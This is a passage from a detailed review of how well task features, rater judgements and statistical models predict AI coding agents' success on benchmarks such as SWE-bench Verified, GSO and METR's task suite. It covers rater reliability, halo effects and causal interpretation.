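| | Codebase scope | the fix may involve much of the codebase |
| | Similar issue likelihood | this is a common kind of problem with known solutions |
| | Side-effect risk | the fix could easily break something else |
| Tests | Edge-case coverage | the tests check many unusual cases |
| Solution | Solution complexity | the code change is complex |
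| Repository | Codebase scale | the project is very large |
| | Fix localisation | the fix is confined to one place |
| | Language complexity | the solution uses difficult languages or tools |

The benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and GSO (making programs faster). Ge and colleagues applied their two-stage method to each benchmark. They first predicted the item difficulties of held-out tasks from the ratings, then predicted each agent's successes and failures.

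| AUC on held-out tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (each agent's average) | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Embeddings | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| 15 ratings | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Ratings and embeddings | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Oracle | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The oracle uses task difficulties estimated from all the results, including the ones it is tested on, so it shows how well the method would do if the features predicted each task's difficulty perfectly. The ratings close 54% of the gap between the baseline and the oracle on SWE-bench Verified, but only about a third on the other three benchmarks.

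These figures aren't directly comparable with Al-Haque and Johnson's 0.863, because a predictor given no information about the tasks scores 0.5 in their study but 0.718 on SWE-bench Verified here.

### The unknown weight of checkability

The 15 ratings include verification difficulty, so the ridge regression must have given it a coefficient. Ge and colleagues don't report any of the coefficients, or an ablation that removes only verification difficulty. The ratings perform strongly together, but without those results we can't tell whether verification difficulty has a large weight, a small one or none.

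Ge and colleagues kept 15 ratings that seemed consistently useful, including verification difficulty. But they left out a rating of the project's testing setup, which ranges from no way to validate a change to a comprehensive set of tests with fast feedback and detailed error messages. That rating is closer than verification difficulty to measuring what an agent needs to check its own work. They may have dropped it because it predicted little, because it overlapped with other ratings, or because the projects in these benchmarks have testing setups that are too similar.

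The highest level of verification difficulty includes rare edge cases, timing problems and bugs that are hard to reproduce, all of which make a fix harder to find as well as to confirm. Even a large coefficient for this feature therefore wouldn't show that agents fail because they have no way to check their work.

Al-Haque and Johnson don't measure checkability directly. They count test files and record whether a project has a test folder, but a project with thousands of tests may have none that exercises the bug in question. They also don't report a separate ablation for these features. Neither study can therefore confirm or overturn the mostly null result on METR's tasks.

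### Predictions that use the correct solution

Both studies use features of the correct solution, which is available to a benchmark designer but not to a manager deciding whether to give an agent an open bug report.

Ge and colleagues measured how much the extra information helps by adding sources in order, starting with the easiest to get. At each stage they showed the language model only the sources included so far, asked it for new ratings, and kept the 15 features with the largest ridge coefficients.

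| AUC with ratings based on... | the problem statement alone | + repository | + tests | + solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.833 | 0.845 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.718 | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.750 |
| GSO | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.728 | 0.774 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.799 |

The manager would usually have only the first two sources. These provide most of the improvement over the baseline on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro, about 60% of it on SWE-bench Verified, and none on GSO, where they reach 0.713 against a baseline of 0.718.

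GSO is unusual because the reference solution sets the pass mark, with agents required to reach at least 95% of the speed of the expert's program. Without seeing that program, a rater can't tell whether the expert found an obvious shortcut or rewrote everything in a faster language. A rater who sees the solution therefore learns part of what the task requires, which an agent that hasn't seen it doesn't know.

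Removing one source at a time again misses the information that sources share. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the repository lowers AUC by 0.005, removing the tests lowers it by 0.008, and removing the solution lowers it by 0.012. Removing all three lowers AUC by 0.059, more than twice the 0.025 sum of the separate losses.

In Al-Haque and Johnson's study, a forecast made without the correct patch would still have an AUC of 0.839. That is encouraging for the manager only if the repository features also work for a project the model has never seen.

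### Why a small fix can still be hard

On its own, patch size strongly predicts success. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that agents solved 48% of tasks whose correct patch changed fewer than five lines in a single file. They solved fewer than 10% of tasks whose patch involved at least three files or more than 100 lines, and none whose patch involved seven or more files. These rates are out of date because the agents are from 2025 or earlier, and the comparison doesn't control for project size or anything else.

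The size of the agent's own patch is a different measure, because it depends on what the agent did. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports that one agent solved 81.7% of the tasks where its patch changed one to four lines and 41.7% of those where it changed more than 100. Patch size was no longer a significant predictor once the researchers controlled for how other AI systems did on the same tasks. The agent seems to have failed more often with long patches mainly because it wrote them for hard tasks.

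Even the size of the correct patch can be a misleading guide to a task's difficulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, examined the results of 19 agents on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. There were 55 tasks that no agent solved, and 12 of those needed changes to no more than ten lines in a single file. People had estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for four of the 12 and between 15 minutes and an hour for the other eight.

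One of the 12 involves matplotlib, a program for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, it doubles a figure's resolution for display. A bug made it save the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reopened the figure. The correct fix changes three lines in the code that saves figures. The best agent found the right file and correctly diagnosed the repeated doubling, but tried to stop it by editing four files that control the display.

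Mehtiyev and Assunção see this as a failure to judge which part of a program to change, and they found similar problems in ten of the 12 tasks. Neither a count of changed lines nor the time estimates would reveal this. But some of the tasks may be unfair. An OpenAI audit cited by Krsteski and Meyer examined 138 tasks from this benchmark that models often failed and found serious problems with the tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them. If a task's tests accept a repair in only one place, a reasonable repair elsewhere will fail.

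Mehtiyev and Assunção also compared the 12 unsolved tasks with 25 that have similarly small patches and that every agent solved. Five of 90 features differed significantly, none of them patch features. One of the five was the number of tests that the fix must make pass, which averaged 2.4 for unsolved tasks and 1.2 for solved ones. At the 5% level, though, 90 features with no effect would produce four or five significant differences by chance. The difference in the number of tests is large enough to follow up, but it disappeared among patches of five lines or fewer.

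Size and structure also predict failure outside bug fixing. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) generated 300 tasks in business software, such as ordering parts and scheduling production. Agents failed more often when a task involved more production stations, orders, suppliers or constraints. Within five attempts, coding agents solved 70.5% of easy tasks and 22.3% of hard ones. But the correlations between features and failure were measured one feature at a time, and the generator makes tasks harder by increasing many of the features together. A program can also check every answer exactly, so the results don't cover tasks whose answers are hard to grade.

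### Do the predictions work on new benchmarks?

Predictions are less accurate on benchmarks that played no part in the fitting. Ge and colleagues fitted their model to three benchmarks at a time and tested it on a fourth:

| AUC on an unseen benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | GSO |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.571 | 0.637 |
| Embeddings | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| 15 ratings | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Ratings and embeddings | 0.674 | 0.719 |
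| Oracle | 0.913 | 0.912 |

The ratings' AUC falls from 0.743 to 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and from 0.778 to 0.743 on GSO. Adding embeddings to the ratings now makes the predictions slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that ADeLe's named scales held up better than embeddings on new benchmarks.

The ratings beat the baseline by more here than on familiar benchmarks, but that doesn't mean they transfer especially well, because part of the improvement comes from better estimates of the agents' abilities. The baseline uses each language model's average success rate on the other three benchmarks, so a model that appears only on an easy benchmark will look stronger than an equally good one that appears only on a hard benchmark. The Rasch model corrects for this. Keeping the Rasch ability estimates and giving every task the same difficulty would isolate the contribution of the ratings,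 but Ge and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Krsteski and Meyer show that such a comparison can matter a lot. In their data from 17 benchmarks, giving every task the same difficulty still yields an AUC of 0.715, and giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty yields 0.806, even though neither method distinguishes harder from easier tasks within a benchmark.

They therefore use rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual difficulties put a benchmark's tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Their predictor uses embeddings, properties of the task text, and measures of how uncertain small language models are when they read another model's reasoning about the task. Its rank correlation was 0.40 on familiar benchmarks and 0.23 on unseen ones. The length of the task text alone gave about 0.1 in both cases.

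In a separate comparison, the methods that did best on familiar benchmarks were not the best on new ones. A random forest had the highest rank correlation on familiar benchmarks, at 0.48, but only 0.13 on unseen ones, while plain linear regression fell from 0.45 to 0.30. The results varied widely between benchmarks, so the exact ranking of methods is uncertain. Still, the forest probably learned patterns specific to each benchmark, and the tree ensembles in Al-Haque and Johnson's study could have learned patterns specific to individual projects.

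### Would another agent find the same tasks hard?

Al-Haque and Johnson's results may partly reflect how the one agent they tested works. For example, having many top-level folders may hinder an agent that explores a project folder by folder but barely affect one that searches for key terms. Al-Haque and Johnson recommend repeating the analysis with other agents.

Scaffold choice may not matter much for strong models. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared agents that used the same language model in different scaffolds. Two agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 had the same outcome on 93% of tasks. Each solved about 79%, so they would have agreed on about 67% if their results were independent. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agents agreed on only 71%.

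Agents with different language models in the same scaffold agreed less, on 47% to 88% of tasks. Low agreement can come from a gap in overall ability rather than from differences in which tasks are hard for them. In the SWE-agent scaffold, Claude 3 Opus solved 15.1% of the tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6%, so they could agree on at most 48.5% of tasks, even if Claude 4 Sonnet solved every task that Claude 3 Opus did.

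The oracle gives each task a single difficulty for all agents, so its AUC of 0.945 on SWE-bench Verified also suggests that the order of difficulty is mostly the same across agents. But agents can fail on the same tasks for different reasons. If large projects usually need complicated fixes, one agent might fail because it can't find the right file and another because it can't write the fix. To distinguish these causes, researchers would have to estimate the features' effects separately for each agent, using tasks where project size and fix complexity don't rise together.

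## How trustworthy are the feature ratings?

A program can count the lines in a patch exactly, but someone has to judge how novel a task is or how much reasoning it needs. Errors in these judgements affect which features seem to matter. Of the four feature sets below, only ADeLe has a published figure for how well its raters agree.

| Features | Rater | Procedure | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
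| METR's messiness factors | Two contractors and a METR researcher | 16 yes-or-no questions per task | None |
| ADeLe's demand levels | GPT-4o | 18 scales from 0 to 5+, one scale per prompt | 0.86 with a human consensus |
| About 25 factors in the 2026 analysis of METR's tasks | GPT-5.4, working inside each task's environment | Mostly yes-or-no questions, all answered in one reply | None, but the author spot-checked some ratings |
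| 54 features of issue-fixing tasks | A program | Counts and measurements | Not needed, because the program gives the same answer every time |

Kwa and colleagues don't say whether all three people rated every task for messiness. Another part of their study suggests that the choice of rater can matter a lot. When contractors scored code changes for METR's own repository, their scores had correlations of only 0.5 to 0.6, compared with about 0.9 for the maintainers' scores. Scoring a finished code change differs from rating a task, but both may require knowing the work well.

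METR's total score is probably more reliable than its separate factors, because adding up 16 answers partly cancels out random mistakes. The 2026 analysis mostly tested its factors one at a time, so it benefited less from this effect.

### How closely did GPT-4o match people?

GPT-4o was the main rater in both the preprint and the *Nature* version of the ADeLe study. To check its ratings, Zhou and colleagues took 50 questions for each of the 18 scales. Three people from a group of five study authors rated each question. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the question until they agreed. Otherwise, they used the majority rating.

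The agreement figures use an index called rWG, which compares the variance of a question's ratings with the variance of random ratings:

rWG = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance if raters picked levels at random)

With six levels, the random variance is about 2.9. By the standard formula, two raters score 1 if they agree, 0.83 if they are one level apart, and 0.31 if they are two levels apart.

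The human raters' average score before their discussions was 0.83. GPT-4o's average agreement with the final consensus was 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for knowledge of applied sciences to 0.94 for verbal expression and knowledge of natural sciences. Scores above 0.7 are conventionally considered good.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Two raters would score about 0.86 if they differed by one level on four-fifths of the questions and agreed on the rest. If they instead chose between levels 2 and 3 by coin flip on every question, they would score 0.91, although their ratings would contain no information. The preprint's main text once calls the 0.86 a Spearman correlation, which would be a much stronger result, but its results table lists the figure as rWG.

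The question raters had also helped write the study, so outsiders with only the rubrics might agree less. Even these raters sometimes misread terms, lacked the knowledge to judge a hard question, or couldn't explain their ratings afterwards.

In the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with two other language models:

| Rater | Agreement with people (rWG) | AUC, familiar tasks | AUC, new benchmarks |
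|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.838 | 0.747 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.835 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.803 | 0.714 |

Ratings from the small Llama model predict success almost as well as GPT-4o's. Forecasts can stay accurate even when the ratings are fairly poor, because an error on one scale matters less when other scales carry similar information. This overlap doesn't help someone who wants to know which scale is responsible.

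### Agreement is not accuracy

Raters can agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose several raters judge how hard it is to verify a bug fix, and they all give high ratings to bugs with long descriptions. They will agree closely, but their ratings will measure the length of the description instead of the difficulty of verifying the fix.

Rating the same question twice doesn't rule this out either. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o's new ratings agreed with its old ones at 0.92. This shows that the order of the options hardly affects the ratings, but GPT-4o could have made the same mistakes both times.

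Measures computed by code show the same problem more plainly, since a program that counts pronouns is perfectly consistent but may not measure clarity.

A better test compares ratings with measured results instead of another rater's opinion. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared language models' ratings of reading and writing questions with difficulty levels based on real test data. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached a weighted kappa of 0.578, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. All the models had trouble identifying hard questions, and the more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty, possibly because models that can easily answer nearly every question are poor at judging which ones are hard for students.

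This concern applies to the studies of AI tasks that used GPT-5.4 as a rater. It matters less for features the model can look up, such as the size of a codebase, than for features that depend on its judgment of difficulty, such as whether known approaches are enough.

Even accurate ratings of what people find hard may not show what is hard for AI. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of how well language models grade short answers, found that models do not necessarily grade badly when human graders disagree, and that they do badly on some questions that people grade consistently. The paper recommends using human agreement to check label quality, but not to predict how a model will perform.

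### What random errors do to a coefficient

The reliability of a rating, written λ, is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between tasks. If λ is 0.7, the other 30% of the variation is error.

Suppose a regression includes a rated feature and a perfectly measured control, such as length, and the two have a true correlation of r. Put the true feature on a scale where its variance is 1. The error then has a variance of (1 − λ)/λ. The regression uses only the part of the rating that length doesn't predict, and this part contains 1 − r² of real variation plus all of the error. The coefficient shrinks in proportion to the real share:

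share of the effect that remains = (1 − r²) / (1 − r² + (1 − λ)/λ) = λ(1 − r²) / (1 − λr²)

With λ = 0.7 and r = 0.6, this is 0.448/0.748, or about 60%. If the feature really lowers success by 10 percentage points per standard deviation, the regression gives a coefficient of −6.0. Part of the remaining effect is attributed to length, which makes its coefficient 2.4 points too negative.

| Reliability (λ) | r = 0 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
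|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 85% | 63% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 60% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 39% | 16% |

Controlling for length makes the shrinkage worse because it removes real variation from the rating and leaves the error.

A well-measured feature can therefore get a larger coefficient than a more important one. Suppose that success falls by 10 points for each standard deviation of worse checkability and by 7 for each standard deviation in the number of files a fix touches. Both features correlate with length at 0.6 and are otherwise unrelated. If the checkability ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and a program counts the files exactly, a regression that controls for length gives coefficients of −3.9 for checkability and −7 for files. Expressing the checkability coefficient per standard deviation of the recorded ratings, as many studies do, only brings it to −5.5.

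This could affect the comparison between patch size and prompt wording in Al-Haque and Johnson's study. Their 27 prompt features alone have an R² of only 0.025. If these features predict success only through the clarity of the prompt, and their best combination has a correlation of 0.3 with clarity, then clarity itself would explain 0.025/0.3², or about 28%, of the variation in success rates. Nobody knows the true correlation, so the 28% only illustrates how much a poor measure can understate clarity's predictive value.

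ADeLe's rWG of 0.86 can't be used as the reliability λ, because rWG ignores how much the questions really differ. An rWG of 0.86 implies an error variance of about 0.41 if the two raters' errors are independent and equally large. The reliability is then about 0.82 if the ratings on a scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 levels, but only 0.59 if the standard deviation is 1 level. With r = 0.6, the scale would keep 74% of its effect at a standard deviation of 1.5 and 48% at a standard deviation of 1.

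### When one impression colours every rating

A halo effect occurs when a general impression influences ratings of separate qualities. For example, a rater who thinks a bug looks difficult may give it high ratings for domain knowledge, verification difficulty and codebase size, even if the codebase is small.

Random rating errors usually make a feature look less important, but a halo effect can make a useless feature look important. Suppose a feature has no effect, while some unmeasured difficulty lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points per standard deviation. If the rater adds half a point to the feature's rating for each standard deviation of that difficulty, and the true ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the feature's estimated effect will be −8 percentage points per rating point.

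Some instructions encourage a halo effect, where a rater's overall impression of difficulty influences its other ratings. Ge and colleagues told the model that explored their coding tasks that it was evaluating them "for difficulty prediction" and would rate "8 difficulty-related axes". In the 2026 analysis of METR's tasks, GPT-5.4 had to rate how hard each task is for AI in the same reply as the other factors. That analysis found almost no effects, so a halo probably didn't create any, but it could have made the factors harder to tell apart.

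A feature's definition can also include difficulty. METR counts a task as a novel situation only if an unusual constraint or property is a significant source of the task's difficulty, so a rater must first decide what makes the task hard.

ADeLe's procedure offers more protection, because GPT-4o rates each scale in a separate prompt that doesn't include its other ratings. The same general impression of a question's difficulty can still influence each rating. This might explain the strong correlations between abstraction, logical reasoning and metacognition, but they might also come from questions that really require all three. Everyday knowledge and social-science knowledge, however, correlate negatively with several other scales, which would be surprising if one impression of difficulty dominated all the ratings.

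A halo isn't necessarily bad for forecasting. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o how difficult each question was without giving it a rubric, its answers predicted success on familiar tasks with an AUC of 0.729. With a rubric for overall difficulty, AUC fell to 0.704 on familiar tasks, and it fell by about 0.04 on new tasks and new benchmarks. GPT-4o's unguided impression seems to contain useful information that the rubric removed. Ge and colleagues mainly want to predict success, so they may lose little by telling the rater what the ratings are for. But doing so makes the ratings less reliable as separate explanations.

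### Raters with the same blind spots

A language model may misjudge a question for the same reason it gets the question wrong. For instance, GPT-4o might miss a trap in a physics problem, rate the problem as needing little reasoning, and then answer it incorrectly. The data would show a failure on an apparently easy question, which would make reasoning look less important than it is.

Zhou and colleagues tested for this by correlating GPT-4o's discrepancies from the human consensus with its failures on the same questions. The correlation averaged −0.06 over the 18 scales, and they conclude there is little or no association.

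The correlations for individual scales vary widely around the average, from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied-science knowledge. With 50 questions per scale, about one of the 18 correlations should fall outside ±0.28 by chance, but five do. Larger discrepancies went with more failures on the scales for applied-science and social-science knowledge, and with fewer failures on those for attention, mind modelling and spatial reasoning. On some scales, GPT-4o's rating errors may therefore be related to its errors in answering the questions, with positive and negative correlations cancelling out in the average.

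Using another company's model as the rater gives more reassuring evidence. DeepSeek-V3's ratings predicted GPT-4o's success on familiar tasks with an AUC of 0.876, about the same as GPT-4o's own ratings, so GPT-4o seems to have no special advantage in predicting its own success. This test would not detect blind spots that both models share, including any that the human raters also share.

In the 2026 analysis of METR's tasks, GPT-5.4 rated the features, and two of the four models tested were closely related to it. Comparing those two with the two Claude models would show whether the ratings work differently for models related to the rater.

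### Features that outsiders cannot see

Nobody outside an AI company knows exactly what its models trained on, so raters can only use how ordinary a task looks to guess whether it is close to the training data. In the 2026 analysis, the definition of this feature listed standard coding, data analysis and debugging as examples of likely training tasks. The resulting factor may measure how conventional a task is, which is related to its closeness to the training data but not the same.

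Agreement between raters is especially weak evidence of accuracy on ADeLe's atypicality scale, which rates how unlikely a question is to have appeared in places such as textbooks and the internet. GPT-4o and the human consensus agreed at 0.83 on this scale, but neither searched a model's training data, so this shows only that they made similar guesses.

Studies also define novelty differently. In METR's messiness score, it means an unusual constraint. In the 2026 analysis, it means a need for ideas that are neither on the internet nor in the materials provided. On Ge and colleagues' atypicality scale, it means that the kind of task is rare. A task can be unusual without needing new ideas, and a famous open problem may need many, so a result for one of these features is weak evidence about the others.

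A rater may also have to solve a task to know whether it needs a new idea. GPT-5.4 rated METR's tasks without reference solutions, and the author suggests that having them might have helped. But a rater who sees a clever solution may find it obvious in hindsight.

### Improving the ratings

Averaging several ratings reduces random error. If three raters each have a reliability of 0.7 and make independent mistakes, their average has a reliability of 0.875. With r = 0.6, the feature then keeps 82% of its effect instead of 60%. Asking the same language model three times helps much less, because it will repeat most of its mistakes. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) used 12 different models to rate exam questions, with and without a rubric. Seven of them also judged which of two questions was harder, and they saw each pair in both orders so that the researchers could detect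 a preference for the first question.

Anchored levels help raters use a scale in the same way, but they can't correct a scale whose examples measure the wrong thing. ADeLe's rubrics describe each level and give three example questions for it, and Zhou and colleagues credit the examples with improving GPT-4o's ratings.

Blind rating, which hides the AI results and ideally the hypothesis from the rater, is the most direct protection against the halo effect, especially if a different rater handles each feature. Hiding the results may be difficult when the rater is a language model, because its training data could include results from public benchmarks.

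Human checks are slow, so it makes sense to concentrate them on ratings that a model is likely to get wrong. ADeLe's raters needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single scale. At that speed, rating all 16,108 questions once on all 18 scales would take about 2,900 to 5,800 hours. *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (2026) proposes a way to identify the difficulty ratings that people would probably dispute, without access to the model's internal probabilities.

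The 2026 analysis was pre-registered, which prevents a researcher from rewording a vague factor until it predicts success. Pre-registration doesn't prevent raters from making errors in the ratings themselves.

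## Can these associations be read as causes?

These associations can be read as causes only with assumptions about what causes what, and those assumptions can't come from the data alone. A coefficient may combine several effects, include only part of one, or reflect how a benchmark's designers chose its tasks. Experiments that change one feature of a fixed task avoid most of these problems. In these experiments, letting an agent run code made little difference to ordinary bug fixes, giving it the benchmark's own tests made a large difference, and leaving out part of the instructions often caused the attempt to fail.

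### Two routes from checkability to success

Checkability may help AI during a task, by letting the agent test its answer, or beforehand, by letting developers train models on such tasks. In a diagram where arrows point from cause to effect, these two routes look like this:

```
checkable → the agent tests its answer → success
checkable → developers train models on such tasks → close to the training data → success
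```

Controlling for closeness to the training data blocks the second route, because it compares checkable and uncheckable tasks that models have practised equally. This comparison suits someone deciding whether to write tests for an agent, since the model's training is already over. It would mislead someone forecasting which kinds of work AI will master next, because the extra practice that checkable tasks get in training is part of what they want to predict.

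In the earlier example of an omitted feature, checkable tasks came out 10 points ahead only because more of them were familiar. If that was a coincidence, checkability did not cause the gap. But developers may have trained on those tasks because a program could grade them. The 10 points would then be a real effect of checkability, and holding familiarity fixed would remove that effect from the estimate. The table of results would be identical in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

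Even for the first route, holding closeness to the training data fixed can introduce a new error. Suppose developers train on a kind of task if a program can check it or if many customers want it. Suppose also that the tasks customers want tend to use popular tools with better documentation, which helps agents directly. If an uncheckable task is close to the training data, it must then be because customers want it, so it tends to have good documentation. Comparing such tasks with checkable tasks that are equally close to the training data makes checks look less useful than they are. To avoid this, a study would have to rate the documentation as well.

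### Messiness and time

The same reasoning applies to controlling for human completion time. Suppose badly organised files turn a one-hour job into a two-hour job. For an agent with a one-hour time horizon, METR's average slope predicts that the extra length lowers success from 50% to 35%. Suppose the mess also lowers success by another 8 points in other ways, to 27%. A regression that holds length fixed will estimate the effect of the mess as 8 points, but tidying the files would raise success by 23 points.

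Alternatively, a larger project may make a task both longer and messier. If the mess is harmless, an analysis that ignores length will still find that messy tasks fail more often. Controlling for length then removes much of this false effect. Controlling for project size would be better, since size may hinder an AI in ways that the time a human needs doesn't capture.

Kwa and colleagues found that messier tasks take people longer. This could be because mess adds time or because something else makes tasks both longer and messier. Their messiness score probably includes features of both kinds. Having to look for information takes people time, while tasks from real work may be both longer and messier because they belong to larger projects. With such a mixed score, neither including task length in the model nor leaving it out gives the full effect of mess.

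The right controls therefore depend on the question:

| Question | Hold fixed | Let vary |
|---|---|---|
| Would tests help this agent with this task? | Closeness to the training data | Whether the agent uses the tests |
| Will AI master checkable work sooner? | Other traits of checkable work, such as customer demand | How much models train on it |
| Does mess hurt beyond the time it adds? | Length and project size | Nothing else on the route |
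| How much would tidying up help? | Project size | Length |

### What a benchmark leaves out

Choosing tasks for a benchmark can narrow the range of a feature, as may have happened with checkability in METR's suite. It can also create correlations between features that are unrelated outside the benchmark.

Suppose designers have 400 candidate tasks that a program can score. Half need obscure knowledge, and half give the agent no way to check its answer, with 100 tasks for each combination. The designers drop most of the tasks with neither difficulty because they are trivial, and most of those with both because they seem impossible. The table shows how many tasks of each kind they keep, with an agent's success rate in brackets.

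| | Agent can check | Agent can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary knowledge | 20 (90%) | 90 (70%) |
| Obscure knowledge | 90 (70%) | 20 (50%) |

Among the candidate tasks, whether a task needs obscure knowledge is unrelated to whether the agent can check its answer. In the benchmark, the agent can't check its answer on 82% of the tasks that need ordinary knowledge, but on only 18% of those that need obscure knowledge. Needing obscure knowledge and being unable to check the answer each lower success by 20 points. However, comparing all the checkable tasks with all the uncheckable ones gives averages of 74% and 66%, a gap of about 7 points, because most of the checkable tasks need obscure knowledge. Entering both features in one regression recovers the 20 points, but only because the designers chose tasks by those two features and someone rated both.

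Requiring a program to score every task can have a similar effect. A program may be able to score a task because the answer is a single number or because the project has tests. If designers drop tasks with neither, every remaining task without a single-number answer has tests, even if the two properties were unrelated before the selection.

Selection by AI results is harder to correct. Kwa and colleagues point out that the questions in two sets, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, were filtered against the best models of the time. A question that looks easy but survives such a filter is probably hard in some way that no rater recorded. This hidden difficulty makes the rated features look less important.

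METR's selection was milder. Its staff wrote 71 candidates for the one-step SWAA tasks without running any models on them, then dropped five that more than one person had failed. METR also made sure that each task in its full suite had been completed by at least one person. That filter is most likely to remove long tasks that are also difficult in other ways, so it may have weakened the link between length and messiness, though the messier tasks in the suite are still longer.

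### Why coefficients expire

A coefficient is estimated from the results of particular models, and it can become inaccurate when better ones appear. One reason is that success rates on easy tasks approach 100%, which leaves little room for a gap between messy and clean tasks. Suppose a messy task always has log-odds of success 1 lower than a clean task of the same length. A weak model might succeed on 5% of clean tasks and 2% of messy ones, a mid-level model on 50% and 27%, and a strong model on 95% and 88%. The gap goes from 3 percentage points to 23 and then to 7, although the coefficient on the log-odds scale stays the same. METR's messiness penalty is in percentage points, so it could shrink for this reason alone.

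The underlying coefficient can change too, because developers look for what their models do badly and train them on it. A published finding that a feature predicts failure gives developers a target. This matters especially for METR's messiness factors, which its researchers chose partly because they seemed to make tasks harder for the models of the time.

There is little direct evidence of such changes. Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of the 31 failed attempts they examined, compared with 2 of 32 for the newer o1. A feature such as "the first approach usually produces an error" would probably have predicted GPT-4's failures better than o1's. But o1 failed on harder tasks, so the two samples aren't fully comparable.

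In the same paper, Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon 7.8 times shorter on the issues in SWE-bench Verified than on METR's own tasks. The newer o1 had a horizon 1.3 times longer on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks. Something about these issues seems to have severely handicapped older models but not newer ones.

Faulty time estimates could produce the same pattern. The paper entered the easiest issues as taking 3.9 minutes because annotators judged they would take less than 15. Four of them took contractors an average of 33 minutes each, more than eight times as long. Multiplying Claude 3 Opus's horizon on these issues, 0.83 minutes, by that error gives 7 minutes, close to its horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks. The estimates for issues of one to four hours were about right, so the errors affected stronger models less. Much of the apparent change may therefore come from a change in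 which timing errors affect the results.

A more specific hint comes from *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which gave agents shortened versions of SWE-bench Verified issues and made them question a simulated user who had the full issue and knew which files needed changing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues where it obtained file locations and 38% of the others. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 67% and 61% respectively. Knowing where to look seems to have helped the newer model less, which was better at finding code by itself.

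The evidence is weak because the models chose when to ask and may have asked about different kinds of issues. The percentages also imply that only about 42 and 58 issues involved file locations. The gap shrank by 15 points between the two models, but a rough 95% interval ranges from a 5-point increase to a 35-point decrease.

A better test would be to rate one set of tasks, run old and new models on all of them, and estimate the coefficients separately for each generation. The two main coding studies can't provide this comparison because Ge and colleagues' model gives a feature the same weight for every agent, and Al-Haque and Johnson studied only one agent.

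### METR's scrambled files

The most direct way to test a feature's effect is to change it and keep the rest of the task the same. Kwa and colleagues tried this with a task that involves searching LaTeX and PDF files for a fact. In the original, the question began "According to the AR report" and asked how many tasks the best agent had completed. In the messier version, every folder name was a random number, files had names like "final" or "my_file", and the prompt said only that the answer was in one of the files.

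People took 24 minutes on the tidy version and 53 on the messy one, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. Given o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and METR's average slope, the longer human time should have lowered its success rate from about 60% to 43%. So o1 did 26 points worse than predicted on the tidy version and 7 points better on the messy one.

The reason seems to be the prompt. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without that clue, it searched more broadly and found the right file more often. The experiment therefore scrambled the names and removed a misleading clue at the same time. Scrambling the names may well have hurt o1, but by less than removing the clue helped it.

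Chance could also explain the difference. If o1 made 50 attempts at each version, the 95% interval for the 16-point rise would run from −3 to +35. Testing all four combinations of old or new names and old or new prompts would separate the effects of the two changes. Still, the case is a reason for caution in using human time to measure difficulty for AI, because the edit more than doubled the time people needed with no sign of hurting o1's performance.

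### Adding and withholding tests

Records of what agents normally do can be misleading about whether testing helps. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined six models on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. In attempts with new test files, agents also ran those files more often when they failed to solve the issue (6.5 times) than when they solved it (4.8 times). The tests probably don't cause these failures. GPT-5.2 may be a stronger model, and any agent has more reason to keep testing when a bug is hard.

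The study then changed the prompts of four models and ran them on the same issues again. Asking for new tests made no difference to the number of issues GPT-5.2 solved and lowered the number for Gemini 3 Pro by 5. Telling models not to write tests lowered it by 13 for Kimi K2 Thinking and by 9 for DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner. None of the changes was statistically significant. Discouraging tests changed the share of issues solved by an average of −2.2 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from −5 to +0.6, so tests may still have a modest benefit.

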